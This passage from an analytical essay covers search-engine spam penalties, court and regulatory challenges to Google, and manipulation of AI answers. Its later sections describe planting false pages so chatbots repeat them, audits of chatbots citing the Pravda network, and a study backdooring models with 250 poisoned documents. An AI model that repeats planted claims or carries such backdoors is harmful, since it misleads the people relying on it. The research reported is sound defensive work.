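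The operator could flood a search with results within 24 hours, and Google took over 48 hours to start counteracting them. People search for a volcanic eruption mainly while it is in the news, so much of the audience had already searched by then. More than half of the hacked sites that actively redirected visitors did so for less than a week, but the operator had others to use.

The network became nearly idle only after the FBI and others acted against the fake antivirus trade in June 2011. Between July and October many of its sites were still infected and still in Google's results, but few were redirecting anyone. The operator tried selling cheap software and sending visitors to pirated films, and by December had stopped redirecting altogether. Wang and colleagues concluded that cutting off the income worked much better than cleaning up sites or labelling results. They studied only one network,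 and other things may have changed that summer, but the operator's attempts to find other income fit their explanation.

Luxury brands attacked the stores directly, obtaining court orders to seize almost 40,000 web addresses over about two years. A new address cost a few dollars, while seizing one through the courts could cost 50 to 100 times more, so the brands usually filed in bulk every few months. By the time a store lost its address, it had typically been visible in the search results for about two months.

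Wang and colleagues saw only 290 seizures among the 7,484 stores in their data, or 3.9%. After 187 of these seizures, the campaign redirected its doorways to a new store, on average within one or two weeks and in one case in less than 24 hours. Some operators moved before the seizure. A fake Chanel store lost one of its addresses on 11 July 2014, but its doorways had been sending customers to another address since the end of June.

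A counterfeit bag that cost about $20 to make could sell for $250, and the Chanel store made roughly one sale for every 151 visits. A single sale would pay for dozens of new web addresses. Seizures could still hurt a particular shop. When Abercrombie's lawyers took the address of one fake British store, its orders fell immediately, but three sister stores carried on as before.

### After each update

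Google has become faster and better at detecting spam since then, but spammers still return between updates. In *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues tracked 7,392 searches for product reviews, such as "best headphones" and "best anvils". They collected the top twenty results from Startpage, which shows Google's results, and from Bing and DuckDuckGo, once in August 2022 and then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. They counted affiliate links, which pay a site a commission when a reader buys something through them.

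Google made eleven substantial ranking changes during the study. Sites that published only automatically generated product lists often disappeared from its results immediately after one of these changes or within two weeks. The most heavily monetised pages carried fewer affiliate links after the updates in September, February and April, but the numbers then gradually rose again. The largest drop came during a two-month gap in data collection that included two updates, so the researchers could not tell which one was responsible.

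Some of the longer-lived sites began by publishing apparently genuine reviews and later switched to mass-produced spam, using up the reputation they had earned. By the time such a site is penalised, its owner has already collected most of the profit. Bing, which says less about its updates than Google does, cut the number of affiliate links on its most heavily monetised pages by almost 70% between February and August 2023, but it still had more than Google.

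The researchers concluded that Google's updates had a noticeable but mostly short-lived effect. Product reviews are an unusually tempting target for spam, so searches for tax forms or bus timetables may not follow the same pattern. The vocabulary of the results also became more repetitive over the year in all three search engines. This may indicate declining quality, though a repetitive review can still help a shopper.

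Independent measurements of search penalties have become scarce since then. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (Robertson, Williams and colleagues, 2025) uses 1.4 million search queries collected from social media to study the banners Google shows when it has only poor or rapidly changing results. These banners warn searchers about the whole page of results and do not penalise any particular site.

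Individual cases suggest that spammers can still easily replace the addresses they lose. The Business Standard's *Deepfake clickbait tops Google search results for harassment victims* describes spammers who exploited the names of Bangladeshi women to send searchers to pornography and betting sites. Researchers told the newspaper that new hacked addresses quickly appeared when Google removed old ones. PPC Land's *Fake earnings stories persist on Google Finance despite two 2026 spam updates* (2026) reports that in July 2026, nearly three weeks after Google began its June update, Google Finance still showed fake news stories from an Ethiopian government address that appeared to have been hijacked. Readers who clicked on them were invited to join a WhatsApp group about trading stocks.

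### Owners with something to lose

A counterfeiter can abandon a web address in a day, and a department store cannot abandon its name. The condition p × L > G shows why this matters if one splits the loss and the gain into visitors and time:

p × v × T > g × t

Here v is the monthly value of the search visitors a site would get honestly, and T is the number of months a penalty lasts. The trick brings in extra monthly income g, which the owner earns for t months before the search engine reacts. As before, p is the chance of getting caught.

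A new counterfeit store has no honest visitors, so v is zero and the left side of the condition is zero too, however often Google catches such stores and however long it bans them. Google can only reduce the gain, by ignoring the trick or reacting sooner. The operator gives up when g × t is less than the cost of setting up another site, which may be very little.

For an established firm v can be large, so the threat of demotion should deter it, but the evidence for this is thin. JC Penney had many customers to lose, yet its link scheme continued until The New York Times exposed it. A famous company caught this way damages its reputation as well as losing visitors, and its competitors may have feared press exposure more than demotion. The evidence also leaves out retailers who considered buying links and decided against it, because their decisions don't get reported.

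Owners' responses to notices are more informative. When Wang and colleagues told nearly 70 owners that hackers had infected their sites, only seven removed the code. Google got a stronger reaction after it upgraded its notification system and began sending more messages about manual actions. In the last week of October 2010, it received more reconsideration requests than in any other week on its chart. Unlike the researchers, Google could give these owners their visitors back. The comparison is rough, since a warning from an unknown academic might look like a scam, and Google's figure does not show how many recipients ignored its messages. But the difference is what one would expect if owners cared mainly about visitors.

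A publisher with a good reputation has something to lose, but it can also profit from that reputation, so it isn't necessarily cautious. In Bevendorff and colleagues' study, the sites that newly entered Google's top thirty for product reviews were most often magazines. Many had found that a cheap review section could make money under a respected title. This broke no rule, at least until Google introduced its site reputation policy in 2024.

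Premise A, that search engines won compliance mainly because they could take visitors away, is therefore too broad. It is plausible for businesses that depend on search, though nobody seems to have measured it well. It is false for disposable sites, which rarely complied. Better detection and neutralisation reduced what those sites could earn, and interfering with their income sometimes stopped them. Since Google handles most spam automatically and without notifying site owners, detection and neutralisation probably kept more spam out of search results than fear of a penalty did.

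### Spam that ranking attracts

Critics of search engines also object that ranking itself attracts the spam that the engines then police. Spammers would have no reason to plant links or repeat keywords if a high position did not bring visitors. Bevendorff and colleagues found affiliate links on 2.35% of the pages in a large sample of the web. The share was 18% among the results of a simple search engine that ranked pages by their words, 29% among Google's results and 42% among Bing's.

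The jump from 2.35% to 18% probably reflects the searches more than the ranking, since people who search for the best headphones want reviews, and reviews often contain affiliate links. The further rise is harder to explain that way. Site owners design their pages to rank well on Google and Bing, not on an academic search engine that few people have heard of. The commercial engines therefore have to deal with manipulation that the academic one does not, and may do worse on this measure even if their methods are better.

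Google also used to give spammers topics by publishing a list of popular searches. Search Engine Land's *The Google Sewage Factory, In Action* accuses the company of polluting the web by publicising trending searches, giving the example "chocomize". Moore and colleagues cite an earlier finding that over 95% of the terms spammers used to manipulate search engines appeared in Google's list of popular searches. Publishers of genuine news could use the same list, but copied articles take less time to produce.

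Google paid some of the spammers, since it supplied advertisements to 81% of the ad-filled sites in Moore and colleagues' study. After the February 2011 change, visits from Google fell by 41% for sites that carried its advertisements and by over 90% for the others. This difference does not necessarily show favouritism, because the sites with Google's advertisements lost far more visits in total, 1.2 million a month, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. The researchers thought that Google had more to gain from good search results than from the lost advertising, and the fall in visits to sites carrying its advertisements supports this view.

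Search engines still have reason to rank pages, since people need some way to choose among billions of them, but any ranking makes first place worth having. This limits what a search engine can achieve by becoming more important. If Google sent twice as many visitors to every site, v and g would both double, and an established shop would face the same choice as before, with larger sums on each side. A spammer with a new address would just have more to gain.

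## How site owners and regulators challenged the penalties

Established businesses have the most reason to fight a demotion because they have the most to lose. Site owners began suing Google over their rankings in 2002, and American courts sided with Google. Two decades later, European and British regulators took up similar complaints on different grounds. In August 2026, Google stopped applying one of its penalties to searches made in most of Europe.

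### Rankings as opinion

Search King ran a network that placed advertisements on websites with a high PageRank, Google's score for the importance of a page. Links from these sites raised the advertisers' rankings, so customers were in effect buying a better position. In 2002 Google lowered the scores of Search King's sites, saying the trade undermined the integrity of PageRank. Search King sued Google for interfering with its contracts with customers and asked a federal court in Oklahoma to order the scores restored.

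The court refused Search King's request on 13 January 2003. Samson's *Search King, Inc. v. Google Technology, Inc* explains that the judge treated a PageRank as an opinion about a site's significance, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects unless it is "provably false". Google admitted that it had deliberately given Search King lower scores than its normal formula would have produced, but the judge did not think this made them false. The judge wrote that Google "owes no duty to rank, or refrain from ranking" any website. Pinsent Masons' *Google wins search rankings case* reports that Google had already restored Search King's score in November 2002, and that the company carried on "as a matter of principle" until the court dismissed the case in May 2003.

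Search King's owner objected mainly to the procedure. He said his company had been "accused, judged and executed without so much as a notice of intent", according to Techdirt's *Judge Dismisses Suit Against Google* (2003). His lawyer, whose comment appears in CITP's *No Injunction for SearchKing*, pointed out that Google had patented PageRank and presented it as objective, and asked how anyone could "invent" an opinion. This is a fair question about the formula, but it is less convincing as an objection to the downgrade, because there Google had overridden the formula on purpose, and a deliberate judgement looks more like an opinion than a calculation does.

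KinderStart, a directory of websites for parents, made a fuller complaint about procedure. It alleged that it lost at least 70% of its traffic on 19 March 2005, and later over 80% of its income from Google's advertisements. It said that Google gave no warning or reason and offered no way to find out whether a site had been penalised. In *Kinderstart.com LLC v. Google, Inc* (2007), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California assumed these allegations were true and still dismissed the case. The monopoly claims required a market, and the court held that search was not one because nobody pays Google to search. The defamation claim failed because KinderStart had not identified a provably false statement, as distinct from an unfavourable opinion.

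Google won again in 2017, in a case over its removal of several sites belonging to a company called e-ventures. The court held that removal was not a false statement and that the First Amendment protected it, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *US Court Sides With Google Over Penalizing Web Sites For Spam* (2017). *First Amendment Protection for Search Engine Search Results* goes further and argues that Google would be within its rights even if its rankings were not neutral. On this view, a search engine resembles a newspaper editor, who owes rejected contributors no hearing. The analogy is weaker when a search engine supplies most of a business's visitors, because a rejected contributor can usually try another newspaper.

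### Appeals inside Google

American site owners had little hope in court, so they could appeal only to Google, by filing a reconsideration request after a manual action. Google can lift a penalty quickly if the owner complies. In May 2024, it began enforcing its site reputation rule, which restricts publishers from renting out their reputation to other companies' pages. About a week later, it had lifted some penalties from sites that had deleted their coupon sections or hidden them from search engines, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google lifts site reputation abuse policy manual actions*.

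A site owner who thinks a Google penalty is wrong has to persuade Google itself to reverse it. In *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024), Google says it does not take "a site's claims about how the content was produced at face value". This is sensible with spammers, but it leaves honest publishers with a lot to prove. Owners of automatically demoted sites have no decision to appeal.

Google also says that its spam policies cover its own properties, but outsiders have little means of checking. In July 2026 the European Commission fined Google €460 million for favouring its own services in search results, part of the total reported in *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026). The case concerned how Google ranked and displayed its services, not spam, but it gave outsiders a reason to doubt that Google enforces its spam policies impartially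 when its own services compete in the results.

### The dispute over rented sections

Complaints about rented sections began well before Google had a rule against them. In 2019 Microsoft's Bing compared the practice to buying links. The same year the founder of Coupons4u, a German coupon site, said competing with sections on famous news sites made it "pretty much impossible" to build an independent coupon business. Google quotes both in *Annex 1* (2026), its defence of the policy to the CMA. It also quotes a co-founder of The Savings Group, which ran coupon sections for publishers, as saying publishers could earn "passive income by essentially leveraging the domain authority they already had".

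Google announced the rule in March 2024 and gave publishers two months to prepare. PPC Land's *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30* (2026) reports that Forbes removed its coupon directory that May. Google widened the rule in November, and in January 2025 it extended its penalties to Italy, Spain, France and then Germany. Search Engine Land's *Google SEO* reports that news websites that had ranked high in the German results for a set of coupon searches had disappeared from them.

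Publishers argued that Google was punishing an ordinary way of paying for journalism. The European Publishers Council complained to the European Commission, and others sued in Germany and lost. According to Google's *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam*, a German court found the policy valid, reasonable and consistently applied. Google's summary of its own win is better evidence of the result than of the court's reasoning.

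Despite the ruling, the Commission opened an investigation on 13 November 2025 under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that requires the largest online platforms, among other things, to rank other companies' sites on fair and non-discriminatory terms. The Commission said Google's policy appeared to affect "a common and legitimate way for publishers to monetise their websites", according to EUbusiness' *Brussels opens probe into Google ‘demoting’ some publishers in search results* (2025). It aimed to finish within a year and could fine Google up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

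Google called the investigation misguided, but in May 2026 it offered to change how it applied the policy to news sites and to make the effects clearer to publishers. The Next Web's *Google offers EU concessions on news-search ranking* (2026) notes that the full terms were not public. On 28 August Google announced that, from 30 August, manual actions under the policy would no longer affect searches made in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein).

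Google presented this as an adjustment to its enforcement. According to Reuters' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine*, a Commission spokesman welcomed "the repeal of this policy" and said the Commission would monitor what replaced it. Google's announcement did not mention an end to the investigation.

### A penalised section after 30 August 2026

The treatment now depends on the searcher's location, not the publisher's. A French newspaper's coupon section can be demoted for a reader in London but rank without a penalty for a reader in Lyon.

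| | Searches outside the EEA | Searches inside the EEA |
|---|---|---|
| Manual action | Lowers the affected section | Has no effect |
| Other treatment | The section can recover if Google accepts a reconsideration request | Google may separate the section from its host, so that over time it ranks independently |
| Rest of the site | Not penalised | Not penalised, though its ranking may shift after separation |
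| Penalties from before the change | Remain | Lifted |
| Notice to the owner | In Search Console | In Search Console |

After separation, Google no longer presumes that the section's pages are as good as the rest of the site. The section does not lose the host's advantages immediately, because Google's ranking systems need time to assess its quality separately. Google says that neither the separation nor a penalty outside the EEA counts against the section when it is ranked for European searchers. Separation is not automatic, even for sections that Google had already penalised.

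Separation is a form of neutralisation. Suppose a rented coupon page ranks third in searches for a popular shop, but would rank fifteenth on its own website. Separation should gradually move it to about fifteenth, while a manual action might move it to sixtieth, where hardly anybody would look.

### Whether Google needed the demotion

Google's best argument is that renting a section of a site amounts to buying rankings. In the example it gave the CMA, a grocery site pays to put its pages on an unrelated site with a better reputation and then outranks a rival grocer that hasn't paid. Searchers see a worse result, sometimes twice, and think a publisher they trust is responsible for it. Google said it had received over 1,000 user complaints before introducing the rule. It also argued that publishers could still host such sections and promote them to their own readers, but couldn't sell their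 position in search.

Google's evidence that the rule helped honest sites is weaker. Google cites HouseFresh, a product review site whose traffic fell in late 2023 and, according to Google, recovered when enforcement began. But this is only one site, and Google made other changes to its rankings in 2024.

Google's supporters add that the DMA discourages strict spam policing. *Google’s Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance*, from ITIF, an American think tank critical of the DMA, argues that a possible fine of up to 10% of turnover gave Google a strong incentive to weaken the policy, whether or not it had broken the law. Google says that reading the DMA too broadly could stop it from dealing with real threats to its results. A company that expects to defend every spam rule before a regulator may write fewer of them, and searchers would not know which rules it had left out.

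The publishers' case is partly about money, because rented sections help to pay for news at a difficult time for the industry. It is also about Google's power, because a reviewer there could remove a source of search income almost overnight, under criteria that kept changing. A publisher that closely supervised its coupon section was safe under Google's wording of September 2024 and at risk two months later, and since August 2026 its contribution to the section has counted in its favour again. Google also told the CMA that the policy was "not a judgement about the quality or desirability of the hosted content". So a section with accurate, useful discount codes could rank lower than it deserved, which doesn't help searchers.

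Lars Lofgren, a content strategist and critic of Google, accused the Commission of protecting large publishers' spam income while ignoring the thousands of independent sites that had lost their traffic when Google changed its algorithms.

The two sides are closer than they sound, because Google told the CMA that it wanted hosted content and its rivals to rank on their own merits, and separation does that if it works. Google already had systems for treating distinct sections as standalone sites in November 2024, when it was still extending the penalties. The remaining arguments for demotion are speed and deterrence. A publisher could rent out a page of Black Friday offers and collect the money before Google's systems ranked the page separately. Separation is also a weak deterrent, as is ignoring bought links. Both arguments are reasonable, but their importance depends on how long separation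 takes, and Google says only that it happens "over time". Comparing the same coupon searches in London and Paris before and after the change would help settle the question.

### Mediation and the British rules

Google now also offers eligible sites mediation if they remain unhappy after a reconsideration request. It did not name a mediator in its August announcement, but an earlier scheme set up under the DMA shows how such a process works. CEDR's *The Google Search Mediation Scheme* describes a free service for businesses based in the EEA:

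1. The business appeals to Google and loses.
2. It asks Google to agree to mediation. If Google agrees, it issues a code, without which the business cannot apply.
3. The business sends CEDR, an independent mediation organisation, a summary of up to 500 words. Google then has ten business days to confirm.
4. CEDR appoints a mediator, who usually holds an online session within 60 business days of the application. The mediator has up to seven hours for each case, including preparation.
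5. If the two sides agree, they can sign a binding settlement. If they don't, the mediation ends without a decision, and the business can still go to court.

CEDR says that 85% of mediations end in a settlement, but not how many of those involved Google. A mediator can get a publisher a conversation with someone at Google who has the authority to settle, which may help a great deal after months of standard replies. But the mediator cannot overrule Google, and Google can generally decline to take part. In mid-August 2026 the scheme also excluded disputes about a site's ranking, which a publisher with a separated section would want to contest. Unless Google and CEDR change those terms, or Google uses a different scheme, the new right will be of little use.

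The British rules are more detailed. On 17 June 2026 the CMA imposed duties on Google, which has until 17 December to comply. Under the CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, Google must rank by objective criteria and apply the same criteria to its own services. It must give publishers at least 30 business days' notice of changes they can act on, and a substantive answer when they ask it to reconsider a manual action. If at least 50 publishers report, within 30 business days, that a change is distorting a market, Google must pass the details to the CMA.

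Only publishers that Google has manually excluded from its index can use an outside dispute process. A newspaper whose coupon section has merely been demoted does not qualify. The CMA's *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026) shows that Google proposed both this limit and the threshold of 50 complaints. The CMA planned to discuss the site reputation policy with Google before the deadline, so British publishers may still get something closer to the European arrangement.

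### Safeguards for a new enforcer

Penalties that hurt site owners enough to change their behavior also give them a reason to fight back. Google ignored blog comment links for years without being sued, because spammers lost nothing they could reasonably complain about. When it demoted newspapers, it faced lawsuits and an investigation, and partly backed down. Anyone who penalizes websites for a new kind of manipulation should expect similar challenges if the penalties hurt, and would do better to set up safeguards at the start than to have a regulator impose them later.

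Site owners first need published criteria, because they cannot comply with a test they have to guess. Full disclosure would also help spammers, so the CMA does not expect Google to release information that would let people manipulate results. Worked examples, such as those Google now gives for coupon sections, are a reasonable compromise.

Site owners need notice before a new rule takes effect and again when someone applies it to them. Spam continues during the notice period, a drawback Google accepted when it gave publishers two months' notice in 2024.

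Google resisted outside review longer than any other safeguard, and still offers it in the weakest form. To be useful, an outside body must be able to reverse a decision before the affected business fails. It should be open to small sites, because large publishers are much better at getting a regulator's attention. It should also cover automatic penalties, because software does most of the demoting. The European change and the British appeal rules deal mainly with manual actions, so an enforcer could avoid much of the scrutiny by replacing its reviewers with a classifier.

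No law would require most new enforcers to do any of this. The DMA applies only to companies the EU has designated as gatekeepers, and the British duties apply only to those with what the CMA calls strategic market status. In the United States, the Search King reasoning would probably protect a smaller company that kept a list of manipulative websites, and a site listed by mistake would depend on the company's goodwill to be removed.

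## What counts as manipulating AI data

Google's definition of May 2026 covers attempts to manipulate its AI responses, but it gives a company that keeps a list of manipulative websites little help in telling manipulation from ordinary publishing. The four tests behind Google's older rules concern a page's purpose, whether people and crawlers see the same thing, the page's value to readers, and the number of similar pages. These tests suit a search engine that sends people to pages, but an AI system often reads the page for them. An honest author may therefore have good reason to write for the machine, and a dishonest author may need only one page.

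### An honest page written for chatbots

Suppose the bicycle shop sells a folding bike and rewrites the product page so that chatbots can answer questions about the bike. The owner replaces a chatty description with a table of sizes, weights and prices, adds headings phrased as questions, and publishes an llms.txt file, a plain-text guide to the site for language models. Everything on the page is true. Marketers call this work generative engine optimisation or answer engine optimisation.

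The purpose test works badly here, because the owner made all these changes to influence what AI systems tell people. Comparing what people and machines see doesn't help either, since customers won't open the llms.txt file. Human visitors may find the new page duller than the old one, but someone who asks a chatbot whether the bike will fit in a car boot gets a correct answer without visiting the shop's site. A test of the page's value should count that person as a reader.

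Google doesn't treat such work as spam. According to Search Engine Journal, the section on common myths in Google's May guide (Google, 2026) says site owners can ignore llms.txt files, splitting text into chunks and rewriting it for AI. This advice concerns Google Search and may not hold for AI agents that carry out tasks on websites. The same list includes inauthentic mentions of a business, which can deceive people, while the other three practices are harmless but unnecessary.

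### An invented hot-dog contest

In 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, showed how little work a dishonest page can take. He published an article on his personal website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", which cited a South Dakota contest that never happened and ranked him first. Within 24 hours Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking, he explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He had also invented traffic police who excelled at Hula-Hooping, and when his interviewer searched for them, Google's AI Overview described an officer who managed traffic while keeping three hoops spinning.

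The hot-dog article, like the bicycle shop's list of the ten best repair shops, would pass most of the older tests. Only its purpose was wrong, and people knew that because Germain told them, which a company selling supplements would not do.

Germain chose an easy subject. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's data showed no measurable interest in the topic, so his page had practically no competition. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then published an article that ranked her first at a later contest, but the AI system she tested still named Germain. He thinks his claim had an advantage because it had appeared in several places, including the BBC article that exposed it as false. One success and one failure can't establish a success rate, but they suggest that the first false claim on a subject with little competition is hard to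 displace, even with another false claim.

*Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the BBC found similar tactics in answers on serious subjects, including medical supplements and retirement finance. In an interview, Germain also cited a study in which about 44% of ChatGPT's answers to "best product" questions drew on a company's own blog post that ranked the company first. He gave the figure from memory and did not name the study, so it is only a rough guide.

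Anyone who finds such a list on the shop's own website can see who wrote it and discount the shop's first-place ranking. A chatbot that repeats the list often leaves out the source. The developer is partly to blame, because the chatbot could have said "according to the shop", which would have made the list ordinary advertising. An openly signed list is therefore closer to boasting than to manipulation. It becomes manipulation if the shop presents it as independent, for example by inventing a reviewer or a road test.

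Germain's page must have worked through retrieval from a live search. Its claim surfaced the next morning, and developers take far longer than a day to train and release a model.

### The Pravda network

The most closely studied case of suspected planting is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. The French government agency Viginum identified the network in February 2024 and traced it to a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimates that the network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year. The non-profit calls the network's apparent aim "LLM grooming", which means filling the web with a narrative so that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, will repeat it.

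Hardly anyone reads the sites. One English-language site averaged 955 visitors a month. This is good evidence that the network isn't meant for readers, though it would also fit a contractor who is paid by volume and doesn't care who reads the sites.

Google's rule on scaled content abuse fits the network fairly well. The rule's examples include scraping feeds and translating them automatically, and running several sites to hide the scale of the operation. An enforcer could apply the rule without checking whether the articles were true.

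NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) tested how much of the network's material reached users. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked ten chatbots about each of 15 false claims the network had spread, using a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a prompt that tried to make the chatbot produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% debunked it, and the rest did neither. Direct links to false Pravda stories appeared in 56 answers, or about 12%.

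Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, reached a much less alarming conclusion. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, using four separate instances of each chatbot in each city, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Four of the 34 used the link to support the claim, but only one of the others identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation, and about a third presented the matter as a case of conflicting reports.

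### Why the two studies differ

The studies are fairly close on links, at 12% and 8%. They differ much more on how often chatbots repeated the false claims, probably mainly because the researchers asked the questions and scored the answers differently.

NewsGuard asked, for example, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", although Ukraine's president had not banned Donald Trump's social network. Six of the ten chatbots accepted the premise. Alyukov and colleagues instead asked whether Zelensky had banned it and requested a yes or no. Two thirds of NewsGuard's questions were leading or hostile, and other research suggests that such wording matters. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a study for ISD, a research group that monitors extremism, collected 300 chatbot answers about the war in five languages. The chatbots cited Russian state-attributed sources in 11% of answers to neutral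 questions and 24% of answers to hostile ones. Still, wording can't explain everything. McKenzie Sadeghi of NewsGuard told DW that even the innocent questions had produced misinformation.

NewsGuard also marked an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a warning to be cautious, while Alyukov and colleagues counted an answer only if it confirmed the claim. They accuse NewsGuard of grouping repeated claims with claims that a chatbot had flagged as disinformation. This is only partly fair, because NewsGuard scored outright debunking separately. Still, the answers with a warning could account for a good part of the gap. Alyukov and colleagues also object that NewsGuard did not publish its full list of questions, so outsiders cannot check how many were obscure.

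The dates may matter too. About seven weeks after NewsGuard published its findings, Alyukov and colleagues reused five of its questions, and by then chatbots could have found the corrections online.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda links to data voids, subjects that reliable sources cover so poorly that searches return whatever else exists. Researchers first used the term for search engines, but it applies equally to chatbots that search the web. None of the 96 answers to general questions, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, contained a Pravda link. The links appeared only in answers to narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would show up across all kinds of questions. They add that the network translates everything it can find, which is an unlikely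 method for targeting data voids.

This explains the links better than it explains the false answers. Gemini never linked to a Pravda site, yet it gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim. Copilot supplied 28 of the 34 links. The study could not rule out that the chatbots made up some of the false answers themselves, but considered this unlikely because several chatbots made the same mistakes.

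Data voids and deliberate planting are compatible explanations. An invented event always starts as a data void, because honest reporters don't cover things that haven't happened. Germain created one with his contest, and Alyukov and colleagues accept that manipulators can create voids. Their evidence mainly counts against the idea that the network's sheer volume has changed what chatbots say about the war in general.

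### Later tests

GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), an October study from an organisation that monitors disinformation, covers only data voids. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each gave 128 answers about contested or false claims that appeared mainly on Kremlin-aligned sites. Both models repeated the claim about 70% of the time. Repeating a claim can be harmless if the chatbot explains where it comes from. Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of these answers, and Mistral in 20%. Claude presented a claim as true in about 20% of all its answers, and Mistral in about 34%.

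A chatbot can give different answers to the same question, so an audit that asks each question once can easily get an unrepresentative one. GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says had not happened. Mistral's answers ranged from no evidence that Russia had taken it to a plain statement that it had.

The largest test covers a much wider range of questions. In *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) criticised earlier work for using few questions and choosing them opaquely. They built software that writes questions from both propaganda and ordinary news. For *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026), they put 6,000 questions to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% of the answers to questions on propaganda themes agreed with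 the Kremlin's narrative, and the rate was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine.

A study by the British think tank Demos lies in between. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that about one in six of 3,000 answers supported claims from a sanctioned outlet founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late Russian mercenary leader. Another 31% used the outlet's narratives without mentioning their origin. Demos uses the term "RAG poisoning" for planting falsehoods on sites that look credible so that chatbots will retrieve them. (RAG, short for retrieval-augmented generation, is the technical name for answering with retrieved pages.)

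| Study | Questions | Answers | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 15 false claims, each worded three ways | 450 from ten chatbots | 33% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 yes-or-no questions, mostly obscure | 416 from four chatbots | 5% supported the claim |
| Maristany de las Casas | 15 questions about the war, in five languages | 300 from four chatbots | 18% cited Russian state-attributed sources |
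| Demos, in InternetUA | Claims from one sanctioned outlet | 3,000 from five models | About 17% supported the claims |
| GDI | Data voids only | 256 from two models | About 70% repeated the claim, and 20–34% presented it as true |
| Greene and Shapiro | 6,000, from propaganda and news | Nearly 90,000 from five models | Under 10% agreed with propaganda when asked about its themes |

The figures measure different things and come from different models, so they don't show a trend over time. Greene and Shapiro probably give the best estimate for a subject that many journalists cover. Their finding is less reassuring about commercial subjects, because few independent people write about a particular supplement or the lawyers in a small town. Questions about those subjects may be closer to GDI's questions than to questions about the war in general, though none of these studies measured that.

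### Effects through training

NewsGuard wrote that "massive amounts" of Russian propaganda are now "incorporated in the outputs" of Western AI systems, but its audit doesn't show whether the chatbots learned the false claims in training or found them through web search. A link in an answer shows that the chatbot retrieved that page. An answer without links could still draw on a search, since GDI found that Claude sometimes searched the web without producing any citations. Researchers could better separate training from search by asking the same questions with web search switched off, using models trained before and after a claim began to circulate.

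Planted web pages could still plausibly influence chatbots through training. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that Wikipedia articles cited the network's sites, and developers commonly train models on Wikipedia. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers removed the network's sites from its training data. But none of these studies shows that planted pages changed a publicly available chatbot through training.

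Researchers have shown the effect on models that they trained themselves. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of this kind, a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. The team trained 72 models and mixed 100, 250 or 500 harmful documents into the data. The documents were meant to make a model produce nonsense whenever a prompt contained a particular phrase and behave normally otherwise. Security researchers call such a hidden response a backdoor.

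The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The largest models were trained on over twenty times as much ordinary text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training data. If the attack had required a fixed share of the data, it would have needed about 5,400 documents to work on the largest models, but 250 were enough.

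The experiment leaves out several obstacles that a real attacker would face. In a related test, further training on clean data gradually weakened the effect. The researchers did not check whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they say they did not demonstrate a complete attack. They also planted backdoors in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, but by submitting harmful examples through a service that lets customers train the model further, rather than by publishing web pages. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also argues that attackers' main difficulty was always getting their pages into the training data, however few they needed.

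The result undermines scale as a test of manipulation. A publisher can produce 250 pages without anyone noticing, since a small online shop may have that many product pages.

The experiment's implications for planted facts are less clear, because Souly and colleagues did not test factual claims. The phrase that triggered the nonsense had no other meaning for the model to learn, so it resembled a data void. Thousands of accurate pages would contradict a false claim about a famous event, but there might be none to contradict one about an obscure product. This is only a guess, but it would make small companies and little-known people the easiest targets.

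### A question about concealment

Falsehood is a poor test for manipulation, even though a lie does more damage when a chatbot repeats it in its own voice. None of the search definitions compared earlier depends on whether a page's claims are true. A ban on falsehoods would cover novels and honest mistakes, and it would be hard to apply in a war, when the facts may remain in dispute for months. It would also miss a propaganda network that misleads people with carefully selected true stories.

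A more useful test is whether a page would work just as well if the developer knew everything about it, including who wrote it, whether its reviewer exists, and whether one owner runs all the sites that seem to confirm its claims. The truthful product page would, but Germain's ranking would have been useless.

| Case | Aims to change AI answers | People and machines see different things | Useful to readers | Many pages | Depends on concealment |
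|---|---|---|---|---|---|
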